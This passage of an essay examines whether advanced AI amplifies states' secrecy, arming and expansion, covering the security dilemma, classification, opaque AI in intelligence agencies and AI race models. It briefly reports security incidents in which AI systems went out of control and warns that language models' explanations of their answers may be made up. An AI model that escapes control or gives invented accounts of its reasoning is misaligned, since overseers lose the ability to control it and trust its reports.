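# Whether Advanced AI Strengthens the Security Logic of States: Secrecy, Force and Expansion

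## What the security logic of states is and what would count as escalation

The security logic of states is a pattern in which a state that fears other states hides what it does, builds up its arms, extends its power and later justifies these actions. Political scientists described the parts of this pattern long before computers mattered to governments. Advanced artificial intelligence may strengthen it, either by making concealment, force and control easier or by giving governments more to fear. Parliaments, courts, treaties and state agencies may also adapt to danger quickly enough to hold the pattern in check. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowing where the pattern comes from and how a real increase in it would differ from ordinary government activity.

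### The security dilemma

The usual explanation of the security logic of states begins with the fact that no authority stands above them. The political scientist John Herz called the resulting problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side without a common authority have to worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate them. To escape the power of others, they acquire more of their own. This makes the others less secure, so they do the same. The accumulation continues, even if none of them is greedy, because none ever feels entirely safe.

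The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, worked out why good intentions fail to solve the problem. He started from Rousseau's parable of the Stag Hunt. Hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Translated to states, everyone likes mutual disarmament best (CC, both cooperate). Next comes being armed while the other is not (DC), then an arms competition (DD), and worst of all is being disarmed while the other is armed (CD). Both sides have the same first choice and may still miss it. If p is the probability that the other side cooperates, and each outcome has a value, the ranking implies that cooperating pays only when

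p > (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)].

Suppose, for illustration, that a state values mutual cooperation (CC) at 4, arming alone (DC) at 3, mutual arming (DD) at 2 and being caught unarmed (CD) at 1. It will cooperate only if it thinks the other state is more likely than not to do the same. If being caught unarmed means conquest, worth −7 instead of 1, the state needs to be more than 90% confident, even though it values peace as much as before. Jervis likewise argued that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

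Officials have reasoned in these terms. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, but not what would happen if neither did. He concluded that Britain should build.

States can rarely be confident of each other's intentions, which are hard to know and can change. A government may be peaceful and even prove it, but its leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". States also fail to imagine how their own actions look to a rival. A state that arms for its own protection knows its motive and assumes that its rival knows it too. When the rival objects or arms in return, the first state concludes that only an aggressor would mind. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson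 and Senator Tom Connally agreed that no nation without aggressive plans had cause to fear the treaty, much as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. Jervis concludes that two states that both accept the status quo but do not understand the dilemma will very likely end up with more conflict than their situation requires, if not with a war.

A state's fear of another is sometimes justified. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, and Jervis counts this among the things that helped destroy Europe. The theory explains how two frightened states can become enemies, but a government can't use it to determine whether the state it faces is frightened or aggressive.

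The concept also appears in Chinese scholarship. 员 (2015), then a doctoral student at Peking University, wrote that Chinese research on Herz was only beginning and that none of Herz's books had appeared in Chinese, and recommended Herz's theory for help in resolving present-day security dilemmas. This is evidence about Chinese scholars, but it is hardly any evidence about how the Chinese government behaves.

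### What makes the dilemma worse

Since anarchy among states is constant and hostility is not, something else must vary. Jervis proposed two conditions.

One is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Here he separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence more than offsets a dollar spent on attack. If it does, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the competition settles down. Arms-race models describe this process in equations. The second is how much a state gains by striking first. If the gain is large, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side planned, regardless of what each spends.

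The other condition is whether defensive and offensive arms look alike. When they can be told apart, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor's arms purchases give others warning. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless, because whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Jervis conceded that many weapons cannot be classified but argued that some clearly can. A fortress cannot invade, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

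| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | States that want only safety act like aggressors; arms races and first strikes are likely | The dilemma persists in a weaker form; peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive arms differ visibly** | Aggression remains possible, but a build-up gives warning | Safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

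Europe before 1914 resembled the top left cell, although Jervis thought it could have been in the bottom right one. Trenches and machine guns already favoured the defender, but the general staffs believed the attacker had the advantage and acted on that belief.

An AI program that finds software flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them, so a state that buys one reveals little about its intentions to rivals. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack overall, because speed and cheap analysis help attackers and defenders alike. If 1914 is any guide, governments' beliefs about AI could matter as much as its capabilities.

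Realists, who explain international politics by states' competition for security and power, disagree about when fear leads states to expand. Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz hold that states mainly want to survive, so fear leads to expansion only under particular conditions and restraint is often safer. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that no state can ever be sure of another's intentions, so fear pushes great powers to gain more power whenever they can.

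### Four tendencies and their harmless relatives

Governments keep confidences, buy weapons, seek influence and explain themselves every day. The security logic concerns narrower forms of each.

**Secrecy** means hiding an action or a capability from people who have the standing to object to it or good reason to respond to it, such as voters, legislators, judges or rival governments. Discretion means withholding only the details from them while they know the substance. For example, an intelligence service is being discreet when it keeps an agent's name from the public but reports the operation to a parliamentary committee. Hiding the operation from the committee as well would be secrecy. The distinction is harder to draw between rival states, because some concealment makes their relationship more stable. A missile submarine whose position is unknown can survive a first strike, which removes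 a reason for a rival to launch one, provided the rival knows the submarine exists.

A state is **arming out of fear** when it builds up its forces because of what it believes a rival has or will soon have. Routine modernisation replaces old equipment on a schedule that would be much the same if the rival's forces did not change. To judge a state's motives, observers usually compare the size of its force with the task it is meant for. In January 1939, Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that German rearmament was defensive. Chamberlain answered that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any longer, and asked what the additional arms were for. His suspicion was right, but Jervis, who reports the exchange, warns that such inferences are often wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others.

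**Expansion** means extending a state's control over territory, resources or other governments' decisions without their free consent. Trade and influence that the other party can decline are related but harmless. Expansion can begin defensively and then lead to more expansion. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard, supposedly to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India. Jervis thought the same process worked with less tangible forms of power, because a state's commitments grow with its power and meeting them takes still more power.

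**After-the-fact justification** means that a government acts first and finds its reasons afterwards, a habit Immanuel Kant listed among the maxims of unscrupulous politics. A cabinet that decides for recorded reasons and releases the record once the danger has passed is only disclosing its reasons late. The difference is whether the reasons existed at the time of the decision, and a secretive government can prevent outsiders from finding that out.

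### AI at the end of 2026, and what Washington calls it

The AI systems that matter most here are large language models, which developers train on text to produce answers, reports and plans. By the end of 2026, the most capable general-purpose ones, called frontier models, also write and run software, search large document collections and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Government agencies use them in routine administration. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* describes a federal portal, opened in September 2026, that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer citizens' questions about government services. These models are less dependable than older software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes them as extremely good at particular tasks but nowhere near superior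 to people at everything, and mentions numerous security incidents that year in which AI systems went out of control.

Readers of US official documents could misread the term "super intelligence", which for now means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should use the new term in place of the old one, and a week later he signed an executive order to that effect. Federal agencies must now use it in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Statutes keep the old term, which only Congress can change, and a proposal for a new legal definition is due by late November 2026.

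Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, described the "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, on 4 October. The force's name does not imply that a system of that kind exists or is near, and neither does the name of the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a set of voluntary commitments by six technology companies. Agencies need not revise older documents, so anyone who compares federal papers from before and after September 2026 has to search for both terms, or the change of vocabulary will look like a fall in activity.

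### The two claims

The amplification claim holds that advanced AI makes the security logic stronger than it would otherwise be. It rests on four premises:

1. States hide, arm, expand and justify themselves afterwards when the checks on them are weak.
2. AI makes each of these things cheaper, or makes the fear behind it greater.
3. The tendencies feed one another.
4. The checks do not grow as fast as the tendencies.

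The first premise is a historical claim whose truth does not depend on AI. The premise about cost and fear covers two different mechanisms. A government might spy more because analysis has become cheap, or it might spend more because it thinks a rival is about to obtain a decisive system, even if neither side's AI works well. The third premise describes a loop in which a hidden programme leads a rival to assume the worst and arm, new forces need bases and supplies abroad, and the government has to justify its secret actions once they come to light. The argument depends most on the final premise, because the others could all be true without making the world more dangerous, provided that oversight, law and agreements between states kept pace.

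The restraint claim holds that institutions can learn from danger and error. In theories of learning, this means that experience lastingly changes their beliefs and rules, not just their tactics for a time. The claim therefore denies that checks lag behind. It also disputes part of the premise about cost and fear, since AI might make it cheaper to audit an agency's records or check that another party is keeping its treaty commitments. Jervis thought inspection could ease the security dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to, because inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. He added that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what the other side will want in ten years.

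Scholars disagreed about restraint long before AI. *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008) recounts that the historian Herbert Butterfield, who described the security dilemma at about the same time as Herz, saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. Jervis's evidence from the Cold War suggests that suspicion can ease, though slowly and only in part. By the mid-1970s, 36 per cent of American military officers in one survey considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether Moscow wanted to control the whole world or just more of it. In a later article, *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis argued that realists and neoliberals, who expect more from international institutions, disagree less about how much conflict there is than about how much of it is unnecessary. The restraint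 claim depends on a good deal of that conflict being unnecessary.

### What would count as escalation

States ran secret programmes long before AI, so the presence of an AI tool in one proves very little. To support the claim that AI amplifies the security logic of states, a finding must show a change from an earlier baseline: more operations withheld from overseers, a faster build-up than in the previous decade, or a lower threshold for using force.

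The change must also be traceable to AI. Defence budgets rise during wars, and governments that feel threatened classify more documents, with or without AI, so timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the change. Better evidence would be internal papers in which officials give AI as the reason, or a comparison between similar agencies, only some of which adopted it. A build-up based on exaggerated beliefs about a rival's AI also counts, because the claim covers fear as well as capability. In that case, however, the remedy would be better intelligence, and controls on the technology might not help.

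Finally, escalation depends on the net effect. If an agency conducts twice as many covert operations and a court gains the power to stop them, both changes count. New restraints should be weighted by how much they prevent, which is little in the case of a committee that can only ask questions.

Some claims are harder to support under these tests than others. Governments tend to publicize their restraint, but successful secrecy leaves no public evidence, so a lack of known cases is weak reassurance. Most public evidence also comes from the United States, and findings about it apply to China or Russia only where Chinese or Russian evidence supports them.

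## Secrecy from the public and from overseers

A government that hides something from a foreign rival usually has to hide it from its own citizens as well. But agencies also conceal things that no enemy could use, so fear of rivals doesn't explain all official secrecy.

### Why agencies keep more secret than safety requires

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic explanation in *Bureaucracy* (1922). Politicians are amateurs compared with their own officials, who protect this advantage by keeping what they know and intend to themselves. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military planning need concealment, but he thought that officials' interest in power carried secrecy far beyond those fields. A badly informed parliament suits officials, so they resist its attempts to investigate for itself. Even an absolute monarch depends on officials who know more than he does. When Frederick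 the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. If Weber was right, secrecy should be hardest to control where the gap in expertise is widest, which is a reason to expect trouble with AI.

Seventy-five years later, an American commission took up Weber's idea. Congress had created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy in 1994, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired it. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) treats secrecy as a form of government regulation. The government publishes ordinary regulations, which concern how citizens must behave, but citizens cannot find out how far secrecy limits what they may know. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation for that reason.

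The commission found that about two million federal officials and another million people in industry could classify information. Outside nuclear energy, presidential orders rather than statutes governed classification. These people made an estimated 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995, and the government held over 1.5 billion pages that were more than 25 years old and still secret. *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997) put the direct cost of secrecy at $5.2 billion for 1996. It reported that 21,871 of the Top Secret decisions in 1995 were "original" and 374,244, or about 94 per cent, were "derivative", meaning that someone had reused already classified information in a new document. A language model that drafts reports from classified files also produces derivative documents, and much faster than analysts do. Unless agencies change their marking rules, the amount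 of classified material will probably grow even if nobody decides to hide anything more.

Much of the older classified material did not need protection. Senator John Kerry, whose committee had reviewed thousands of classified pages about missing soldiers, thought that a couple of hundred at most still needed it. He said the classification usually hid political embarrassment. Moynihan believed that secrecy also led to bad decisions. In 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed a thousand Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. US agencies had the survey, but the government still went ahead in 1961 with the Bay of Pigs invasion, which was supposed to set off a revolt. Moynihan suspected that officials would have taken the survey more seriously if it had been classified.

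The commission proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for secrecy, to justify keeping anything secret for more than ten years, and to release nearly everything after thirty. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations were never carried out. Some limits on secrecy did work in the 1990s. Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) reported that agencies were declassifying faster than ever and that new classification decisions had dropped to a record low of around three million a year. It also reported that many agencies openly defied the new requirements.

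### The double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, argues in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes this old problem worse. The outer box is classification, which keeps outsiders from learning which operations an agency runs, who approved them, and what intelligence and tools the agency relies on. The inner box is the AI model. A neural network computes its outputs using a vast number of numerical settings, and no single setting stands for "this man is a terrorist", so even the engineers who built it usually cannot trace why it gave a particular answer.

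In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes how opaque AI models make secret activities harder to oversee. Overseers want to know whether an action was lawful and competent, who is responsible for it and what justified it. When an agency relies on an opaque model, the action's lawfulness may depend on how the model works, and its competence on how good the model's predictions are. Responsibility is harder to assign because an error may come from the user, the agency or the programmer. Officials could already decline to justify a decision because it was classified, and now they may also be unable to justify it.

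Legislators lose the ability to choose what to investigate. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025), co-director of the Brennan Center's programme on liberty and national security, reviews Deeks's book. She agrees with Deeks that members of Congress may not know whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report, how much autonomy a weapon has, or whether that autonomy contributed to civilian deaths. They may also not want to know, since both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China.

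Courts generally defer to the executive on national security. Deeks has modest hopes for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in secret. She expects its judges to ask about training data and error rates when the government relies on AI to justify targeting someone. Patel doubts that they would ask for so much unless Congress required it. The government also collected the communications of nearly 300,000 people in 2024 under a programme known as Section 702, for which the court approves only the ground rules, not the individual targets.

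An agency's own lawyers can see many of its secrets but may be consulted too late. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's podcast about the book, Deeks worries that agencies buy a tool, start using it and then leave their lawyers to fix the legal problems. By then, programmers have already settled some of the legal questions. She cites an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers to write software that applied a speed limit to the same driving data. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent and a third a detailed specification. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets because each had to decide questions such as whether three seconds of speeding counted. Surveillance law is far vaguer than a speed limit, and few people would see the programmers' choices in a classified system.

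Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, face a similar difficulty. They can demand files, but they learn less from them about how a judgement was reached when officials relied partly on a model.

At a panel described in Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*, the law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if it is accurate, differs in kind from the highly secret methods that intelligence agencies already use. One difference is that an inspector cleared to examine an AI system may still not understand it. She can listen to an intercepted phone call and judge for herself what it means, but she would learn very little from a model's settings.

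### The developer's secrets

Weber thought that a secret was safer in a company's books than in a public authority's files. Agencies now buy their most capable models from companies, so depending on the contract, even an official with every clearance may not learn what data the developer used, how it tested the model or what it changed in the latest update. Patel quotes Deeks's warning that companies could misrepresent how reliable their systems are or resist sharing data and algorithms with the government. Patel also thinks companies are unlikely to restrain the agencies, because they have lobbied for AI in national security and warned against regulation.

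In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, objected to their use for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for "any lawful purpose" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Contract terms can therefore limit what an agency does, and the dispute publicized terms that the parties could have kept private. But the restraint was weak, since the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

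Agencies can avoid some trade secrecy by choosing open models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centres on its Nemotron models, whose internal architecture users can inspect and modify. Agencies using these models don't need the developer to agree to share that information, but the models are still as hard to interpret as other neural networks.

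### Asking why a system flagged someone

Suppose a member of a congressional intelligence committee learns that an agency has flagged one of her constituents as a possible threat, and she asks why.

If a human analyst made the judgement, an overseer could request the reports he read, the standard he applied and his supervisor's comments. She could question him in a closed hearing, ask what would have changed his mind and compare his answers with those of a colleague who saw the same file. Deeks makes this point about cabinet secretaries, whom members of Congress can keep questioning until they get closer to the truth. The analyst's account might still be false. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Deeks, pointed out that people often invent reasons for what they did without knowing it.

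If a model flagged the man and the agency kept records, she could see exactly which data went in, what score came out and what score was needed to trigger a flag. Engineers could also remove one item, such as a trip abroad, and run the model again to see whether the flag disappeared. Analysts can't be tested this way because they can't forget the trip and judge the case afresh.

She could also ask for error rates. Suppose the system screens a million people, of whom 100 are real threats, and it catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. That adds 9,999 wrong flags, so fewer than one flagged person in a hundred is a threat. She would have good reason to doubt the flag on her constituent, and she could hardly get a comparable figure for one analyst's hunches.

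She would find it much harder to get a reason she could trust. A language model asked to account for its answer will produce a plausible explanation, but Deeks warns on Rozenshtein and colleagues' podcast that such explanations may be made up. The agency would find it hard to tell whether they were. Running the model again could show that the trip mattered, but not why the model treats such trips as suspicious. The training data might offer a clue, if the developer agreed to share it. She may not even know that a model was involved, since an agency's summary need not mention it. So although a model is easier than an analyst to audit across a million cases, it is harder to question about a single case, which is what the constituent mostly cares about.

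### What is public about classified use

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would bring frontier models onto its classified networks. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, lists the suppliers as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. The department described the purposes broadly, as combining data, improving understanding of a situation and supporting decisions. Financial Express observed that officials gave no details of how they would use the tools. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also has a classified annex. Journalists have provided more specific information. TechSpot reports that the military used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

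Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for the military. Published test results for a commercial model may not apply to a version altered for the military. The White House was also developing secret safety measures with companies, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as ad hoc.

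Reporting rules have lagged behind the spread of AI through classified systems. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to compile yearly inventories of national security AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, but Patel notes that it made no provision for publishing them. In October 2026 senators from both parties proposed that the defense secretary create new reporting requirements for frontier models in use. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary. The American record up to then thus shows AI spreading through classified systems faster than overseers gain new powers. It does not show that agencies withhold more operations from Congress than before, and evidence of such an increase would better support the amplification claim.

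Evidence from other states consists mostly of legal texts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes transparency duties on many systems but exempts those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. They resemble the office secrets that Weber described. Neither law shows how intelligence agencies use frontier models, and China has no independent press or opposition legislators to expose such uses.

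### What AI could do for openness

AI could also make it cheaper to reduce secrecy. The Moynihan commission counted a backlog of 1.5 billion pages of old classified records. Reading them at a page a minute, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would take one person about 14,000 years. A language model could sort them far faster, compare them with what is already public and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers. The commission blamed the backlog partly on agencies' reluctance to spend staff and money on old papers, and cheaper review would make that reluctance harder to justify.

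DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a pilot for handling classification with AI, and a memo that blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for endangering the department's mission. The memo's argument is based on military efficiency, and the same tool can help officials classify papers faster as well as release them faster.

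The commission's vice chairman, Representative Larry Combest, warned in his *Vice Chairman's Foreword* that hasty bulk declassification might expose intelligence sources and methods. He considered the duty to protect informants at least as important as the case for openness. A model that wrongly released only one page in 100,000 would still make 15,000 mistakes across the backlog, and any one of them could identify a living informant. An official is more likely to get into trouble for a harmful release than for needless secrecy, so agencies have a reason to set the model to withhold too much.

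Logging is a more promising use. Software can record every query, retrieved document and answer, and an inspector could run a second model over a year of these records to find searches for journalists' names or flags that nobody reviewed. Rozenshtein told the panel on Deeks's book that AI could be a "lawyer's best friend" and help bring about the lawful government that reformers have long wanted. But logs cover only what officials do on the system, and officials can keep a sensitive decision off it. Moynihan recounts that the Clinton administration never wrote down its decision not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia, because papers might leak.

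Some secrecy about AI is justified. If an agency published the inner workings of a model that finds flaws in power-station software, criminals and hostile states could copy it. That risk justifies guarding the model from theft, but not keeping a cleared committee from knowing that the agency uses the model, on whom it uses it, and how often the model is wrong.

### Whether overseers could use such tools

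Patel gives reasons to doubt that existing oversight bodies could make much use of these tools. The 2024 memorandum gave a large share of AI oversight to privacy and civil liberties offices, which have historically lacked the access and resources for their work. In 2025 the administration was also making sweeping cuts to oversight staff. Agencies' chief AI officers must both promote AI and check it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is independent, has access to classified information and has examined facial recognition at airports, but it would need a much broader mission and a larger budget.

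Deeks wants a law, modelled on the rules for covert action, under which the president would approve high-risk uses of AI and notify Congress. Patel replies that such rules assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas a battlefield system may run day and night. Congress would first have to define which of the system's outputs count as events worth reporting. A model could help committee staff search the logs for these events, but the law would have to give the committee the logs, or the agency would decide what Congress could search.

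The president is in a much better position. Rozenshtein also warned the panel that a president could use AI to monitor whether officials across the executive branch were following his priorities. Such monitoring could deter the whistleblowers on whom Deeks partly relies. Lederman said at the same event that intelligence officials already had to give the president what he wanted or lose their jobs.

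Surveillance law offers a more encouraging precedent. Congress required the executive to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. Patel infers that the government could publish more about national security AI than people usually assume. However, the court's judges had already written down their reasons, and for most decisions that involve AI, Congress would first have to require someone to record the reasons.

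## Secrecy between rival states

Secrecy about what an agency is doing reduces legislators' influence over it, and may also lead a rival government to assume the worst and arm. American officials did so after 1957, when they came to believe the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. Declassified files show how wrong they were about this "missile gap" and how they discovered their mistake.

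### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Soon afterwards it put the first two satellites into orbit. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that Moscow could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975).

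A panel of missile experts had predicted 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but by late August the Soviets had made only 15. The agencies dropped the idea of a crash programme and lowered their projections, but the estimate they approved in February 1960 was still far too high.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Agencies' joint projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
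| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies made these projections without having found a single operational launch site. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Analysts reasoned that missiles could still have been deployed undetected, because U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country. They had more trouble explaining why nobody had seen the builders, since they estimated that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers. The Air Force concluded that the United States was missing the evidence.

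Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, admitted in a February 1961 note that the evidence on deployment was very poor and that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because they considered the ICBM the one threat to which the United States had no answer. With so little evidence, each service could defend the figure that suited it. In August 1960, the Army and Navy expected 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA's director expected 400, and the Air Force expected 700.

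New sources settled the argument. An American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and another photographed an ICBM site in December. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM programme barely existed. Analysts also learned that the Soviets were testing newer missiles, which gave them little reason to deploy many of the cumbersome first model. In June the agencies cut their estimate for mid-1961 to between 50 and 100, and in September they put the current force at 10 to 25, which was still somewhat high.

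Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) report in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the United States had built 40 ICBMs by 1961 and had more than 1,000 by 1965. They think Moscow might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But Washington built more than nine-tenths of its missiles after learning how small the Soviet force was. Ignorance can explain why the United States began in a hurry, and perhaps some orders that were hard to cancel, but it explains much less of the four years of building that followed. The Soviet force also grew, and a later estimate published by the State Department gives it 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964.

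Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

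Satellites could correct the missile estimates because a launcher is large and stays in one place. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting". A trained model is a file, so a state with one copy can make thousands if it has the chips to run them. Analysts can photograph a data centre and estimate its power supply, but the same kind of chip can be used to serve customers, train a new model or look for flaws in a foreign network. In *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from the developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues ask whether AI will make important discoveries inside data centres that outsiders can barely observe.

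One proposal is to measure how much output of a given quality a country's AI computers can produce, and how quickly its government could redirect them in an emergency. These figures would help, but they would measure only capacity. The 1960 projections of Soviet missile numbers had the same weakness. The lower projections assumed the output of one factory and the higher ones assumed the output of two, but both were wrong because the Soviet leadership had decided not to deploy many missiles of that type.

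Testing a rival's models is only a partial remedy. A model may fail a problem with little computing time and solve it with more, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks an ability. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. A government can also test only the models it can obtain. Developers can use a new model internally before they release it, and armed forces may have their own versions, so published models indicate only the minimum a rival can do. Estimates of anything beyond that are guesses, but worried leaders will still want a number, as they did from Kent.

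Officials with the same evidence may also guess differently, as the American services did in 1960. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes this point about military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians in a single government.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

The missile gap suggests that rivals would be safer if they knew more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that this can be wrong when the danger is an accident and not an oversized arsenal. In their model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. A team that skimps on safety gets there sooner but may cause a disaster that hurts everyone. The model works as follows:

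- Each team has a capability c. Chance sets it between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, always wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

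Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, and suppose that A has a capability of 1.6 and B of 1.4.

If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Giving up one percentage point of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But because each team expects to win half the time, it would also raise the chance that the team causes a disaster by half a point, so neither team gains by doing it.

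If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium both teams choose s = c/(1 + e), and neither would gain by changing its strategy alone. A therefore chooses 0.8 and B 0.7. A wins, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, B knows that it can overtake A by setting its safety slightly more than 0.2 below A's. When A's safety is s, overtaking is worth about s − 0.2 to B, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, which is zero here because e = 1. A can deter B only by lowering its own safety until overtaking is worth no more to B than losing, at s = 0.2/e = 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster to 80 per cent.

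Had B's capability been only 0.4, public knowledge would have helped. A would have seen that its lead was safe and chosen full precautions, whereas an uninformed A would still have run a 20 per cent risk. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
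| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lowering µ makes corner-cutting matter more relative to skill, and in this example it removes the advantage of private over public knowledge. Lowering enmity (e) as well makes public knowledge safer than private knowledge. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is the gap divided by e, so halving e doubles safety, up to the maximum of 1. When capabilities are private, halving e from 1 raises safety by only a third.

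The result also depends on assumptions fixed throughout the table. The team with the slightest lead is certain to win, each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, only the winner's carelessness does harm, and the teams cannot bargain. When nobody knows any team's capability, teams do not know even their own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position because the researchers did not know how hard AI was or which approach would work. Governments that already use frontier models know more than that, so the relevant comparison for them is between private and public knowledge.

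### When luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the slightest lead wins. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by some lead wins with probability

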